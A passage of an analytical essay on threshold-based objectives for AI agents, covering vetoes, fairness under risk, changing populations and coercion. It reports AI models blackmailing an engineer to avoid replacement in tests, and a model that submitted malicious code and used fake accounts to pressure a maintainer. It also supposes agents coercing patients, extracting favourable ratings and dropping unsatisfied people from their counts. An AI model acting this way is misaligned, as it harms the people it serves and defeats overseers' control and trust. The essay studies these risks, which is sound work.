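Suppose that agreement is worth twice as much as a veto. With two parties, each only has to be 50% confident that the other will accept. With 101 parties, each has to be about 99.3% confident in every one of the others. If 29 parties are only 50% confident in each other, agreement has to be worth about 270 million times as much as a veto. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the parties decide independently. If they can talk to each other, or know that they tend to think alike, agreement may be much easier.

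Giving more weight to people with more at stake doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because people can overstate their stakes. *The Axiom of Consent* suggests relying on evidence that others can audit, and perhaps capping the weights. This could work for needs such as medicine or income, but it would help less with satisfaction, because nobody else can check how much a person minds the noise on a hospital ward.

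### People who object to others doing well

Unanimity can fail even when everyone is honest. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), David Dalrymple (known as davidad) argues that plans for powerful AI should be as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. A *Pareto improvement* makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Dalrymple compares each plan with a world without superintelligence, so each person's threshold is in effect their score in that world.

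Cederborg replied that no plan could pass this test. Suppose two people, Gregg and Jeff, are deeply committed to punishing heretics. They define heresy differently, and everyone is a heretic according to at least one of them. Whenever a person's life improves, Gregg or Jeff therefore thinks the world has become worse, and neither will accept compensation. Two people among billions can thus veto every improvement to anyone's life. In the 2025 post, Cederborg generalises the argument, saying that whatever a powerful AI does, including nothing, somebody will regard the result as worse.

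The argument depends on how strong these objections are. Suppose that Gregg gains $g$ in his own life and Jeff gains $j$, and that each subtracts $w$ times the other's gain from his own score. Both accept only if

$$g\ge w\,j \quad\text{and}\quad j\ge w\,g$$

If both gains are positive, both people can accept the outcome only when $w$ is at most 1. With $w=0.5$, the agent can give each person 4 points, and each score rises by 2. With $w=2$, the same gift lowers each score by 4, and no other pair of positive gains is acceptable to both people. A lottery doesn't help either, because the expected gains have to meet the same two conditions.

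Ordinary dislike therefore does not rule out every improvement, and people do trade with others they dislike. Cederborg's argument requires people whom no benefit could win over. A population of billions seems likely to contain a few of them, so the argument is strong against a plan that all of humanity must accept. It is much weaker for a hospital ward or a company, which may well have nobody like Gregg.

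Changing the baseline helps only a little. If designers compare each plan with the AI doing nothing, doing nothing always passes. But it may be the only plan that does, because someone might tolerate an idle AI and still object to an active one that doesn't punish heretics.

### Leaving out people or preferences

Cederborg shows that if designers ignore fanatics and ask only people who are willing to compromise, the smaller group can still choose very badly. Suppose the group has two members. One wants heretics to suffer and considers half of humanity heretics, and the other is an altruist who wants people's lives to go as well as possible on average. Everyone would have a score of 2 without the AI. The heretics were not asked, so they cannot veto an outcome that lowers their score to −5 and raises everyone else's to 10. The average is then 2.5, and both members accept.

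A more promising reply is to ask everyone but count only what they want for their own lives. Gregg's threshold would then depend on such things as his health, income and freedom, and he couldn't fall below it because other people were happy. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) gives an argument for this from welfare economics, which is that the allocation of resources shouldn't depend on how much goodwill or malice there happens to be in a population. It also cites the economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who want welfare economics to recognise people's preferences about others. They argue that it makes little sense to design policies as if everyone cared only about their own consumption.

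Excluding preferences about how other people live would remove kind preferences as well as malicious ones. A father could no longer reject a plan because it would harm his daughter, and she would be protected only if she had a threshold of her own. It can also be hard to tell which preferences to exclude. A man may object to his neighbour's loud music because it keeps him awake, but he might also say that her religion disturbs his peace of mind. Some deadlocks would remain even after the exclusion. For example, two believers may want the same ancient stones for different temples, and neither demand is about how anyone else lives.

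Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, proposes a compromise for rules that add up people's utilities. Counting preferences about others can lead to paternalistic policies, which force people to do things, or forbid them from doing things, because others want it. Mori therefore lets these preferences affect only each person's weight in the total. This prevents others from directly overruling someone's choices about their own life, though it may leave unpopular people with less weight. The compromise can't help with a unanimity rule, which has no weights to adjust.

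Cederborg's own proposal is to give each person meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. In one example, a man likes to crack his knuckles and wants to stay that way, while everybody else wants the AI to change him. An AI that carries out the will of the group would change him, but one that gives him this influence would leave him alone.

Cederborg regards such influence as necessary for safety but not sufficient, and admits that the condition is underspecified. The condition works well for knuckle-cracking because the habit affects nobody else. If two separated parents each want their child to live with them, each preference concerns both the child and the other parent, and the condition doesn't determine who should have the final say. The economist Amartya Sen's liberal paradox also arises from conflicts between private choice and what others want.

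## How chance, time, grouping and population size change the result

An agent told to make sure everyone reaches a threshold can meet that instruction on one reading and badly miss it on another. The threshold may apply to people's expected scores or their actual ones, to one day or a whole life, and to individuals or groups. The readings may also differ on who counts as "everyone". For example, an agent can satisfy everyone on average and still leave somebody unsatisfied at every moment. These readings agree only if nothing is uncertain, scores never change, the agent judges people one by one, and the same people exist whatever it does.

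### Before and after a coin toss

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a threshold of 4, and an agent tosses a fair coin to decide which of them scores 10 and which scores 0. Before the toss, each has an expected score of 5. Afterwards, one of them has 0. Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it is based on people's prospects before the outcome is known, and *ex post* if it is based on the results. The lotteries that everyone accepts are acceptable ex ante, so this coin toss would qualify because both expected scores are above the threshold.

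| Option | Expected scores | Expected number satisfied | Expected total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 10 to Ann | 10 and 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Toss a coin for the 10 | 5 and 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Give 5 to each | 5 and 5 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that compares options only by expected scores rates the coin toss the same as the equal split, while one that uses only the number of people satisfied or the total shortfall rates it the same as giving everything to Ann.

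Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's theorem on similar grounds. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness*, illustrates the objection with a good worth 1 to whichever of two people gets it. The sum of utilities is 1 whether the first person gets the good, the second person gets it, or a coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of ½. A society that maximises the sum therefore gains nothing by tossing the coin. Diamond thought it did gain something, because the toss gives both people a "fair shake".

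One reply to Harsanyi's critics is that they describe the outcomes too coarsely. Ann getting the good after a fair toss is a different outcome from Ann getting it through favouritism, so a utility function can give them different values. *Fairness and risk attitudes* partly accepts this, but points out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether this can be done without contradiction. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, instead change Harsanyi's axioms to allow for ex ante fairness. One simple quadratic function multiplies the two people's expected utilities, giving 0 if either person gets the good outright and ¼ if they toss a fair coin for it.

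An artificial agent could use both kinds of judgement by minimising the expected total shortfall and breaking ties by expected scores. It would then rank the equal split first, the coin toss second and giving Ann the 10 outright third. It would also have to remember the toss. Otherwise, after Ann won, it would face the same choice between giving her the 10 and tossing for it, and would toss again.

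Expected scores also depend on whose probabilities the agent uses. Suppose a coin toss gives 10 points to Ann on heads or to Ben on tails. If Ann is 90% sure of heads and Ben is 90% sure of tails, each expects 9 points. Both would accept the toss even with thresholds of 8, although it awards only 10 points in total. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), society can respect unanimous preferences both ex ante and ex post when the probabilities are given, but not when they are uncertain.

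### The same dispute among AI researchers

Fan and colleagues train agents to do well ex post, measuring each episode by its *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of people's scores, which is zero if anybody gets zero. Ann and Ben's expected scores have a Nash welfare of 5, but the result of every toss has a Nash welfare of 0. Fan and colleagues' agent would therefore choose giving each person slightly less than 5 for certain over the toss.

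Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. Their method steers an already trained agent towards fairer choices, and they apply their welfare function to expected scores. They argue that maximising expected welfare can't guarantee fairness, because the welfare function isn't linear. Their function gives the largest weight to the lowest score. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the coin toss is worth 5 and a certain 4.9 for each person is worth 4.9, so the agent would toss the coin. That seems a poor guarantee of fairness if the agent performs the task once, but it is easier to defend if the agent repeats the task often enough for luck to even out.

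The ex post objective is also harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare in every case, unless a vast class of problems thought to be hard can be solved efficiently. This is because the agent may have to hand out indivisible items, and finding the best way to share them out is already hard. An agent judged on expected scores avoids this difficulty because it can divide the chance of getting an item as finely as it likes.

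### Why several thresholds don't reduce to one

The coin toss also refutes a claim made in the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that several targets can be replaced by a single target for the smallest margin. According to that claim, an agent that wants two expected scores to exceed their thresholds can just require the expected value of the smaller margin to be above zero.

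When Ann and Ben toss for the 10, the winner is 6 above the threshold and the loser is 4 below it. Each person's expected margin is +1, but the smaller margin is −4 whoever wins:

$$\min_i\,\mathbb{E}[s_i-t_i]=+1 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_i\,(s_i-t_i)\bigr]=-4$$

The coin toss meets both of the original targets but fails the combined one. The expected minimum is never higher than the smallest expected margin, so the combined target is stricter. The two are equal when nothing is uncertain, which may be why the reduction looks harmless.

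No other way of combining the scores into one utility function would work either. Giving the 10 to either Ann or Ben is unacceptable, because the other person then misses their threshold. If a single function puts both outcomes at or below some cut-off, its average over the two is also at or below that cut-off, so the coin toss can't be acceptable under that function when both of its outcomes are unacceptable.

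The difference matters for the argument that a satisficer can build a maximiser to do its work. Suppose the agent could also give Ann and Ben 3 each. A maximiser of the expected smallest margin would choose this, because the smallest margin would be −1, compared with −4 with the coin toss. Both people would then miss expected-score targets that the coin toss would have met. An agent with several targets isn't safe just because of this, and designers who care about results may well prefer the stricter target, but adopting it would change the objective.

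### Small risks and shared risks

In *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) develop an ex post threshold rule. It adds up people's shortfalls in each possible state of the world, perhaps counting large ones more heavily, and ranks options by the expected total. Points above the threshold only break ties. If the threshold is 5, someone with a 99% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of 0 has no shortfall ex ante, because their expected score is 9.9. Ex post, they have a 1% chance of falling 5 short, so their expected shortfall is 0.05.

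This rule can go against what everybody wants. Suppose the threshold is 5 and everyone faces the same risk:

- Plan A gives everyone exactly 5.
- Plan B gives everyone 100 with a probability of 99%, and 4 otherwise.
- Plan C gives everyone 5 with a probability of 99%, and 4 otherwise.

Everyone's expected score is lower under plan C than under plan A, so A is better than C. Plans B and C differ only above the threshold, so if shortfalls have absolute priority, A is also better than B. But everyone's expected score is 99.04 under B and only 5 under A. Adler and colleagues use this conflict to prove that no ranking can both give shortfalls absolute priority and always prefer the plan that gives everyone a higher expected score, even when everyone faces the same risk.

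An artificial agent that followed this rule would give up any amount of surplus to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of falling short, which is the certainty problem again. Knight suggests giving surplus points a small weight, which would help. In this example, any weight above about 0.0001 would make the agent choose B.

*Assessing risky social situations* proposes a compromise called the *expected equally-distributed equivalent*. For each possible result, the agent finds the score that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. It then averages these scores. If everyone gets the same score in each possible result, this average is the expected score, so the agent chooses B. If people's scores differ within a result, the agent rates that result lower because of the inequality.

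Suppose that Ann and Ben both get 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Each has the same 50% chance of 10 as in the contest, where only one of them could win. Adler and colleagues' rule treats the two arrangements as equally good, and they defend this by noting that neither person's prospects have changed. Under the compromise, with square roots as the measure of inequality aversion, the shared fate is worth 5 and the contest only 2.5. An agent told to maximise the chance that everyone is satisfied would also choose the shared fate, because it satisfies both people half the time and the contest never does. But the shared fate also has a 50% chance of satisfying nobody.

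A demand for 95% certainty is ambiguous in the same way. If each of ten people has an independent 95% chance of reaching their threshold, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

### Averages over time

If Ann's score alternates daily between 9 and 1, her average is 5. She meets a threshold of 5 on average but falls 4 short every second day. Her average would be the same if she scored 9 for the first half of her life and 1 for the second.

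Whether the average is the right measure depends on what the score describes. Money from a good month can pay for a bad one, but a comfortable night doesn't relieve a patient's agony the next night. Adler and colleagues score each person by the well-being of their whole life. This gives each person one number, but someone still has to decide how to score a life that alternates between 9s and 1s.

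Averaging is more attractive when people have to take turns. Fan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair, the assistant needs to know who got their favourite in previous weeks. An agent that ignores the past can do no better than toss a coin each week.

Suppose an agent chooses either Ann's or Ben's favourite each week, which is worth 10 to that person and 0 to the other, and each of them needs an average of at least 4. If the agent tosses a coin each week, it has about a 66% chance of satisfying both over ten weeks, because one of them may win fewer than four tosses. Over a hundred weeks, the chance rises to about 96%. If the agent instead remembers who won last and alternates, it is certain to satisfy both over two weeks.

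An agent that averages over a long period can also neglect someone for much of it. If Ann has had 10 for twenty weeks, the agent can leave her at 0 for the next thirty and still give her an average of 4. Requiring an average of 4 over every four-week period would prevent this, but it would add many more thresholds that the agent might be unable to meet.

### Averages over groups

Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions usually compare groups, such as men and women. A tempting way to apply a threshold is to require every group's average score to reach it, which is the criterion in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, show how badly this can go wrong. Here is their example with numbers added and a threshold of 10:

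| Group of 100 | Most members | The rest | Average | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 people at 10.2 | 5 people at 2 | 9.8 | 95% |
| Second | 95 people at 9 | 5 people at 50 | 11.05 | 5% |

The second group passes and the first fails. If the threshold is what a person needs to survive, 95% of the people in the second group are starving.

Hertweck and colleagues propose comparing the share of each group that reaches the threshold. They measure this separately from how many people reach it overall, because a population can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, 95% of a population may be satisfied while the remaining 5% all belong to one group, or every group may have the same share of satisfied members when that share is only 1%.

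An agent can also equalise the share of satisfied members across groups by making the better-off group worse off. Hertweck and colleagues discuss avoiding this by instead requiring a minimum share in every group, such as 90%. Both versions count only how many members are satisfied, so neither distinguishes a group whose unsatisfied members are at 9 from one whose unsatisfied members are at 0. Hertweck and colleagues have in mind goods that are useless in partial amounts, such as a pill that doesn't work if halved.

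Whether a group's average meets a threshold also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose four people score 9, 9, 1 and 1, and the threshold is 5. If each person who scores 9 is paired with one who scores 1, both pairs average 5 and pass. If the two people who score 1 are paired together, their pair fails, although nobody's score has changed.

### When the number of people can change

Suppose an agent looks after ten people with a threshold of 5. Eight of them score 6 and two score 3.

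| Change | Number satisfied | Fraction satisfied | Total shortfall | Capped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 80% | 4 | 46 |
| Remove the two unsatisfied people | 8 | 100% | 0 | 40 |
| Add ten people at 6 | 18 | 90% | 4 | 96 |
| Add ten people at 6 and ten at 0 | 18 | 60% | 54 | 96 |

An agent that maximises the satisfied fraction or minimises the total shortfall does better by removing the two people it has left unsatisfied. An agent that maximises the number of satisfied people gains nothing by removing them, but it does better by creating more satisfied people, even if it creates just as many who have nothing. With a fixed population, minimising the total shortfall is the same as maximising the capped total. The two objectives differ once the agent can remove people, because removing the two unsatisfied people reduces the shortfall but also takes their scores of 3 out of the capped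 total.

An agent can remove people from the population it scores without killing them. A hospital agent that scores only its current patients could discharge the ones it can't help, and a planning agent could prevent the births of people likely to be badly off. Scoring whole lives gives some protection against killing, because a person who dies early still counts and probably has a lower lifetime score, but it gives no protection against preventing births.

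If an objective uses the fraction of satisfied people among everyone who has ever lived, an agent's decisions could also depend on ancient history. Suppose the agent could found a town in which 85% of people would be satisfied. This would raise the overall fraction only if fewer than 85% of past people were satisfied. Adler and colleagues argue that the lives of unaffected people should make no difference. For example, they write that if archaeologists proved that Cleopatra's life was miserable, this shouldn't influence policy today.

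### Critical levels

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, propose a family of rules for cases where the population can change. These rules use a threshold $t$ and a *critical level* $\alpha$. Adding a person whose lifetime score is exactly $\alpha$, without affecting anybody else, makes things neither better nor worse. In a simplified version, the agent first minimises the total shortfall

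$$\sum_{s_i<t}(t-s_i)$$

and, if two options tie, chooses the one with the higher value of

$$\sum_{s_i\ge t}(s_i-\alpha)$$

The full version gives more weight to larger shortfalls. It can also add a fixed penalty for each unsatisfied person, and as the penalty grows, the rule comes closer to counting how many people fall short.

Bossert and colleagues prove that the critical level can't be below the threshold if shortfalls have absolute priority and raising someone's score is always an improvement. Suppose the threshold were 5 and the critical level were 3. Adding someone at 3 to a population of unsatisfied people would then be neutral, so adding them at 4 would be an improvement. Because shortfalls have absolute priority, this improvement would outweigh any gain above the threshold. Adding the person at 4 would then be better than adding them at 10, which contradicts the assumption that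 raising someone's score is always an improvement.

With a critical level of 7, the rule no longer rewards the agent for creating ten people at 6, because the total shortfall stays the same and the second sum falls by 10. The rule also firmly rejects creating ten people at 6 and ten at 0. But the agent still gains, without limit, by creating people above 7. And because a life at 6 counts as −1 in the second sum, the agent would prefer that some of the satisfied people had never existed. Lowering the critical level to 5 fixes this, but then creating people at 6 counts as an improvement again.

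The rule doesn't solve the problem of removal. Removing the two unsatisfied people cuts the total shortfall to zero, and the rule gives absolute priority to reducing the shortfall. For the same reason, it ranks a world with one person at 5 above a world with a billion flourishing people and one at 4.9.

Bossert and colleagues also show which of their rules avoid two problems in population ethics. Derek Parfit's *repugnant conclusion* is that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Gustaf Arrhenius's *sadistic conclusion* is that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. On a scale where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a rule in this family avoids both conclusions if and only if its threshold is zero and its critical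 level is above zero.

This improves on the standard critical-level version of utilitarianism, which always implies one conclusion or the other. But it helps little if the threshold marks the point at which a person is satisfied, because a life can be worth living and still fall far short of that. With a threshold of 5, adding one person at −1 creates a shortfall of 6, while adding seven people at 4 creates a total shortfall of 7, so the agent would add the person whose life is worse than nothing.

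Bossert and colleagues leave out chance. Adler and colleagues include it but assume a fixed population, leaving changing populations to future work. An agent that plans far ahead would have to handle both chance and a changing population. Designers of an agent with a narrower job can avoid much of the difficulty by fixing the list of people at the start and keeping everyone on it. In a hospital, for example, a patient who died would stay on the list with a score of zero, and a discharged patient would still be scored, so the agent couldn't improve its results by dropping either from the count. Anyone who arrived later would have no protection until somebody added them to the list.

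## Meeting thresholds by coercion

Force may be the easiest way for an agent to bring people up to their thresholds, even if the agent keeps everyone on its list and scores them accurately. The agent could sedate a noisy patient so that his neighbour sleeps, or punish people who say they are unhappy. Whether such methods count as coercion depends partly on how the person would have fared without them, and philosophers disagree about how to judge that.

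### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from an account that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it roughly as follows. P coerces Q if P wants to stop Q from doing something, P credibly tells Q that doing it will have a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and Q holds back partly to avoid that consequence.

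Threats and offers can both take this form. A robber will harm a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, and a salesman will withhold a holiday unless the customer pays. We tell them apart by comparing the result the person likes less with a *baseline*, the situation they would normally be in. The robber is making a threat because being harmed is worse than the passer-by's baseline, in which she keeps her valuables and comes to no harm. The salesman is making an offer, since people who pay nothing normally get no holiday anyway. On the usual view, only threats coerce.

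But "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does what he wants. Refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual, so the proposal looks like an offer, although it is plainly coercion. Nozick answered that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the person would prefer. Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether refusing would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, and whether they have any reasonable choice but to give in.

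Harry Frankfurt proposed a third baseline, which is what the person would face if the proposer contributed nothing. One of his reasons, according to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), is that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal when an agent already controls someone's care. Suppose a hospital agent has neglected a patient for weeks, leaving her with a score of 3. Proper care would raise it to 7, and with no care at all it would be 1. The agent proposes to restore proper care if she reports that she is satisfied. If she refuses, her score stays at 3.

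| Baseline | Baseline score | Effect of refusing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has been happening | 3 | No change | Offer |
| What she is entitled to | 7 | 4 points worse | Threat |
| What would happen without the agent | 1 | 2 points better | Offer |

The agent's conduct counts as coercion only under the baseline that depends on an ethical judgement. An agent could estimate the other two baselines from data.

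### Three ways to reach a threshold by force

The hospital agent's proposal would extract a favourable report, a tactic that works whenever the score comes from what people say. An agent that needs a rating of 7 from the patient could also leave her care as it is and threaten to make it worse unless she gives that rating. Designers could rely on independent measures such as blood tests, but these can't show how lonely or bored she is.

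An agent can also restrain one person to satisfy another, even when the scores are accurate. Suppose a patient can't sleep because the man in the next bed talks all night. If the talker has a score of 9 and a threshold of 5, the agent can sedate him, which lowers his score by 4 points, without creating a shortfall. This doesn't count as a loss under either the headcount rule or the capped total.

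Finally, an agent can meet a threshold by removing people's means to complain or leave. A hospital agent could disconnect the call button if it counts patients as satisfied unless they complain, or lock the doors if it counts staying as acceptance.

Under Nozick's account, coercion requires a proposal, so locking a door isn't coercion. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) describes Nozick's approach as based on pressure on a person's will and contrasts it with an approach based on enforcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are good reasons to treat threats and direct force as two methods of one activity. Prisons, for example, keep people in with both walls and penalties for escape. Designers should probably use the broader meaning of coercion, because an agent that avoided only threats could still lock the doors.

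### Evidence that AI systems pressure people

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional workplaces. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known test, in which a model had access to company emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Anthropic stressed that it had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer other options.

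Later training greatly reduced this behaviour in Anthropic's models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) averaged results from three tests, of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

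In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) said that October that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

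AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model used deception to complete its task, though nobody had told it to. In some runs, faulty instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. But it also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI couldn't be certain when the model knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation. Their *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Newer Claude models began the attack far less often in replays, according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6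 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also used fake identities to deceive developers in simulations.

Neither Anthropic's 2025 experiments nor AISI's tests gave a model the goal of satisfying people, so they don't measure how often an agent with that goal would use force. The blackmail was a threat in Nozick's sense, while the fake accounts were closer to deception. Still, an agent that couldn't meet its threshold by permitted means would be in much the same position as Mythos 5 was when it believed that no permitted solution existed.

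### Two readers and one book

An agent may have a reason to control people even when nobody obstructs it, because some people care what others do in private. The economist Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), concerns two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's explanation that Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book.

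Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading:

- If either Prude or nobody will read the book, Prude decides, and he chooses nobody.
- If either Lewd or nobody will read it, Lewd decides, and he chooses to read it.
- If one of the two men will read it, both prefer that it be Prude.

Together these judgements form the cycle that Econlib sets out:

$$\text{nobody} \succ \text{Prude} \succ \text{Lewd} \succ \text{nobody}$$

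Society ranks every outcome it could pick below some other one. Sen proved that any rule will produce such a cycle for some set of preferences if it always follows unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one private choice each.

An agent with thresholds faces a slightly different problem. Let both men have a threshold of 5 and these scores:

| Who reads the book | Prude's score | Lewd's score |
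|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 2 |
| Prude | 5 | 9 |
| Lewd | 1 | 6 |

If the agent leaves them alone, Lewd reads the book and Prude ends up at 1. Both men reach their thresholds only if Prude reads it. He might agree to read it if Lewd promised not to, but once he had that promise, he would rather leave the book unread, so the agent would have to supervise him to make sure he read it.

With a threshold of 1 for Prude, the conflict disappears. Both men are satisfied when Lewd reads the book, so the agent can leave them alone, although both would prefer Prude to read it. Sen's cycle depends on always following unanimous preferences, and a satisficer doesn't have to do that once everyone has reached their threshold. This advantage of thresholds depends on people not setting them too high.

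### When one person's satisfaction requires control of another

Now suppose Ann is satisfied only if Ben stops practising his religion at home. Each has a threshold of 5.

| | Ann | Ben | People satisfied | Capped total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ben alone | 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Control Ben | 7 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The headcount rule, the capped total and maximin all favour controlling Ben, and so does the plain total, by 12 to 11. The outcome even passes the test for unanimous acceptability, because that test only compares Ben's score with his threshold, and he still meets it after losing 3 points.

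If Ben's threshold were 8, the capped total would be higher for leaving him alone, by 11 to 10. But if a second person felt as Ann does, it would be higher for control again, by 15 to 14. So a higher threshold protects Ben only against a small number of people who object to what he does. Requiring everyone's acceptance would protect him better, but then Ann could veto leaving him alone, and the agent would have no acceptable outcome to choose.

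### Rights as fixed constraints

Designers could instead forbid the agent to violate certain rights, however much satisfaction a violation would produce. Nozick took this view of Sen's paradox in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that rights limit which outcomes society may choose among and are not part of how it ranks them. If Ben has a right to practise his religion, the agent can't consider controlling him, and Ann stays at 3.

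That seems like the right result, but fixed constraints are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Almost everything an agent does carries some risk of violating somebody's rights, so banning all such risks would stop it from acting. If designers allow a 1% risk for each decision, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent decisions is about 63%. A limit on the total risk would avoid this, but the agent might use up its allowance early and then have to stop.

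Designers also have to decide whether people can give up their rights. If Ben can, the agent has a reason to press him to do so. If he can't, the same rule would stop Prude and Lewd from making a bargain they both want.

A list of rights also protects people only from violations that its writers anticipated. AISI hadn't specifically told Mythos 5 to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Training results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that showing a language model examples of good conduct is often not enough either. Examples that included reasons worked much better, but the habits they give a model are weaker than a fixed constraint.

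### A separate threshold for freedom

Another option is to give each person a freedom score $f_i$ with its own threshold $c_i$, and require both

$$s_i \ge t_i \quad\text{and}\quad f_i \ge c_i$$

A comfortable prisoner would then fail the test, because comfort couldn't make up for captivity. This is better than adding freedom to the satisfaction score, where enough comfort could outweigh the loss of freedom.

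The agent still places no value on freedom above the threshold. Suppose the designers measure freedom by the number of activities open to a person. If Ben has 100 and his threshold is 80, the agent can take away any 20, including practising his religion, complaining and leaving. It could remove more if it added enough new activities, such as watching extra television channels, to keep the count at 80. Designers could give the most important freedoms greater weight or protect them individually, but they would be writing a list of rights again. And if the agent can't meet both of a person's thresholds, it still needs a rule for which one to lower.

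### Counting acceptance only when refusal is safe

Coercion works by making refusal costly, so designers might count a person's acceptance only if refusing would leave them no worse than their baseline $b_i$:

$$s_i(\text{refuse}) \ge b_i$$

The robber's victim then hasn't accepted anything, because refusing would put her below her normal situation. The neglected patient's favourable report doesn't count either, if her baseline is the 7 she is entitled to.

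If her baseline is her recent score of 3, the report does count. This baseline gives the agent a reason to neglect people before it bargains with them. Designers could prevent this by fixing the baseline at the patient's score on the day she arrived, but that score soon goes out of date. If her illness would have lowered her score by 3 points whatever the agent did, even an honest proposal would fail the test. Designers could avoid both problems by setting the baseline at what she is entitled to, but somebody would have to decide what that is.

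The test also permits offers that exploit people who are already desperate. If an agent offers a starving man food in return for his silence about its misconduct, refusing leaves him as hungry as before. Some philosophers consider such an offer coercive because the man can't reasonably refuse it.

A rule about acceptance also protects only the people whose acceptance the agent needs. If Ann freely accepts a plan to control Ben, her acceptance satisfies the rule, but the rule doesn't protect Ben. He needs his own veto, which brings back the risk of deadlock.

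### Promoting power instead of satisfaction

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a larger change in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their agent tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they might want, without learning what they actually want. For each person $i$ and each possible goal $g$, it estimates the probability $p_i(g)$ that the person would succeed if they pursued that goal. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes, limited knowledge and expectations about others. The person's power, measured in bits, is

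$$W_i=\log_2 X_i,\qquad X_i=\sum_g p_i(g)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can choose between two goals and is certain to achieve whichever they choose has $X_i=2$, which is 1 bit of power. The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, which makes the measure averse to risk. With $\zeta=2$, for example, someone who can choose among four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, has $X_i=4\times\tfrac14=1$, which is 0 bits. The agent therefore prefers to give people reliable options.

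To combine people, the agent uses

$$-\Bigl(\sum_i \frac{1}{X_i}\Bigr)^{\eta}$$

with $\eta$ slightly above 1, which also discourages large swings in power over time. Because $1/X_i$ grows quickly as $X_i$ falls, the agent tries to avoid leaving anyone with very little power. Taking someone from 1 bit to zero adds ½ to the sum. No gain for one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for that, because that person contributes at most ½ to begin with.

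Heitzig and Potham connect this property with minimal individual rights, but it doesn't hold when several other people gain. Suppose three people each have 1 bit, so the sum is 1.5. If one drops to zero and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to $1+\tfrac18+\tfrac18=1.25$, and the agent prefers the result.

The agent only *softly* maximises this quantity: it is more likely to take better actions, but doesn't always take the best one. This still differs from satisficing, because more power is always better. *A Fair Objective* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proves which formulas and parameter ranges follow from certain desirable properties.

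The 2025 paper works out what such an agent would do in several simple situations:

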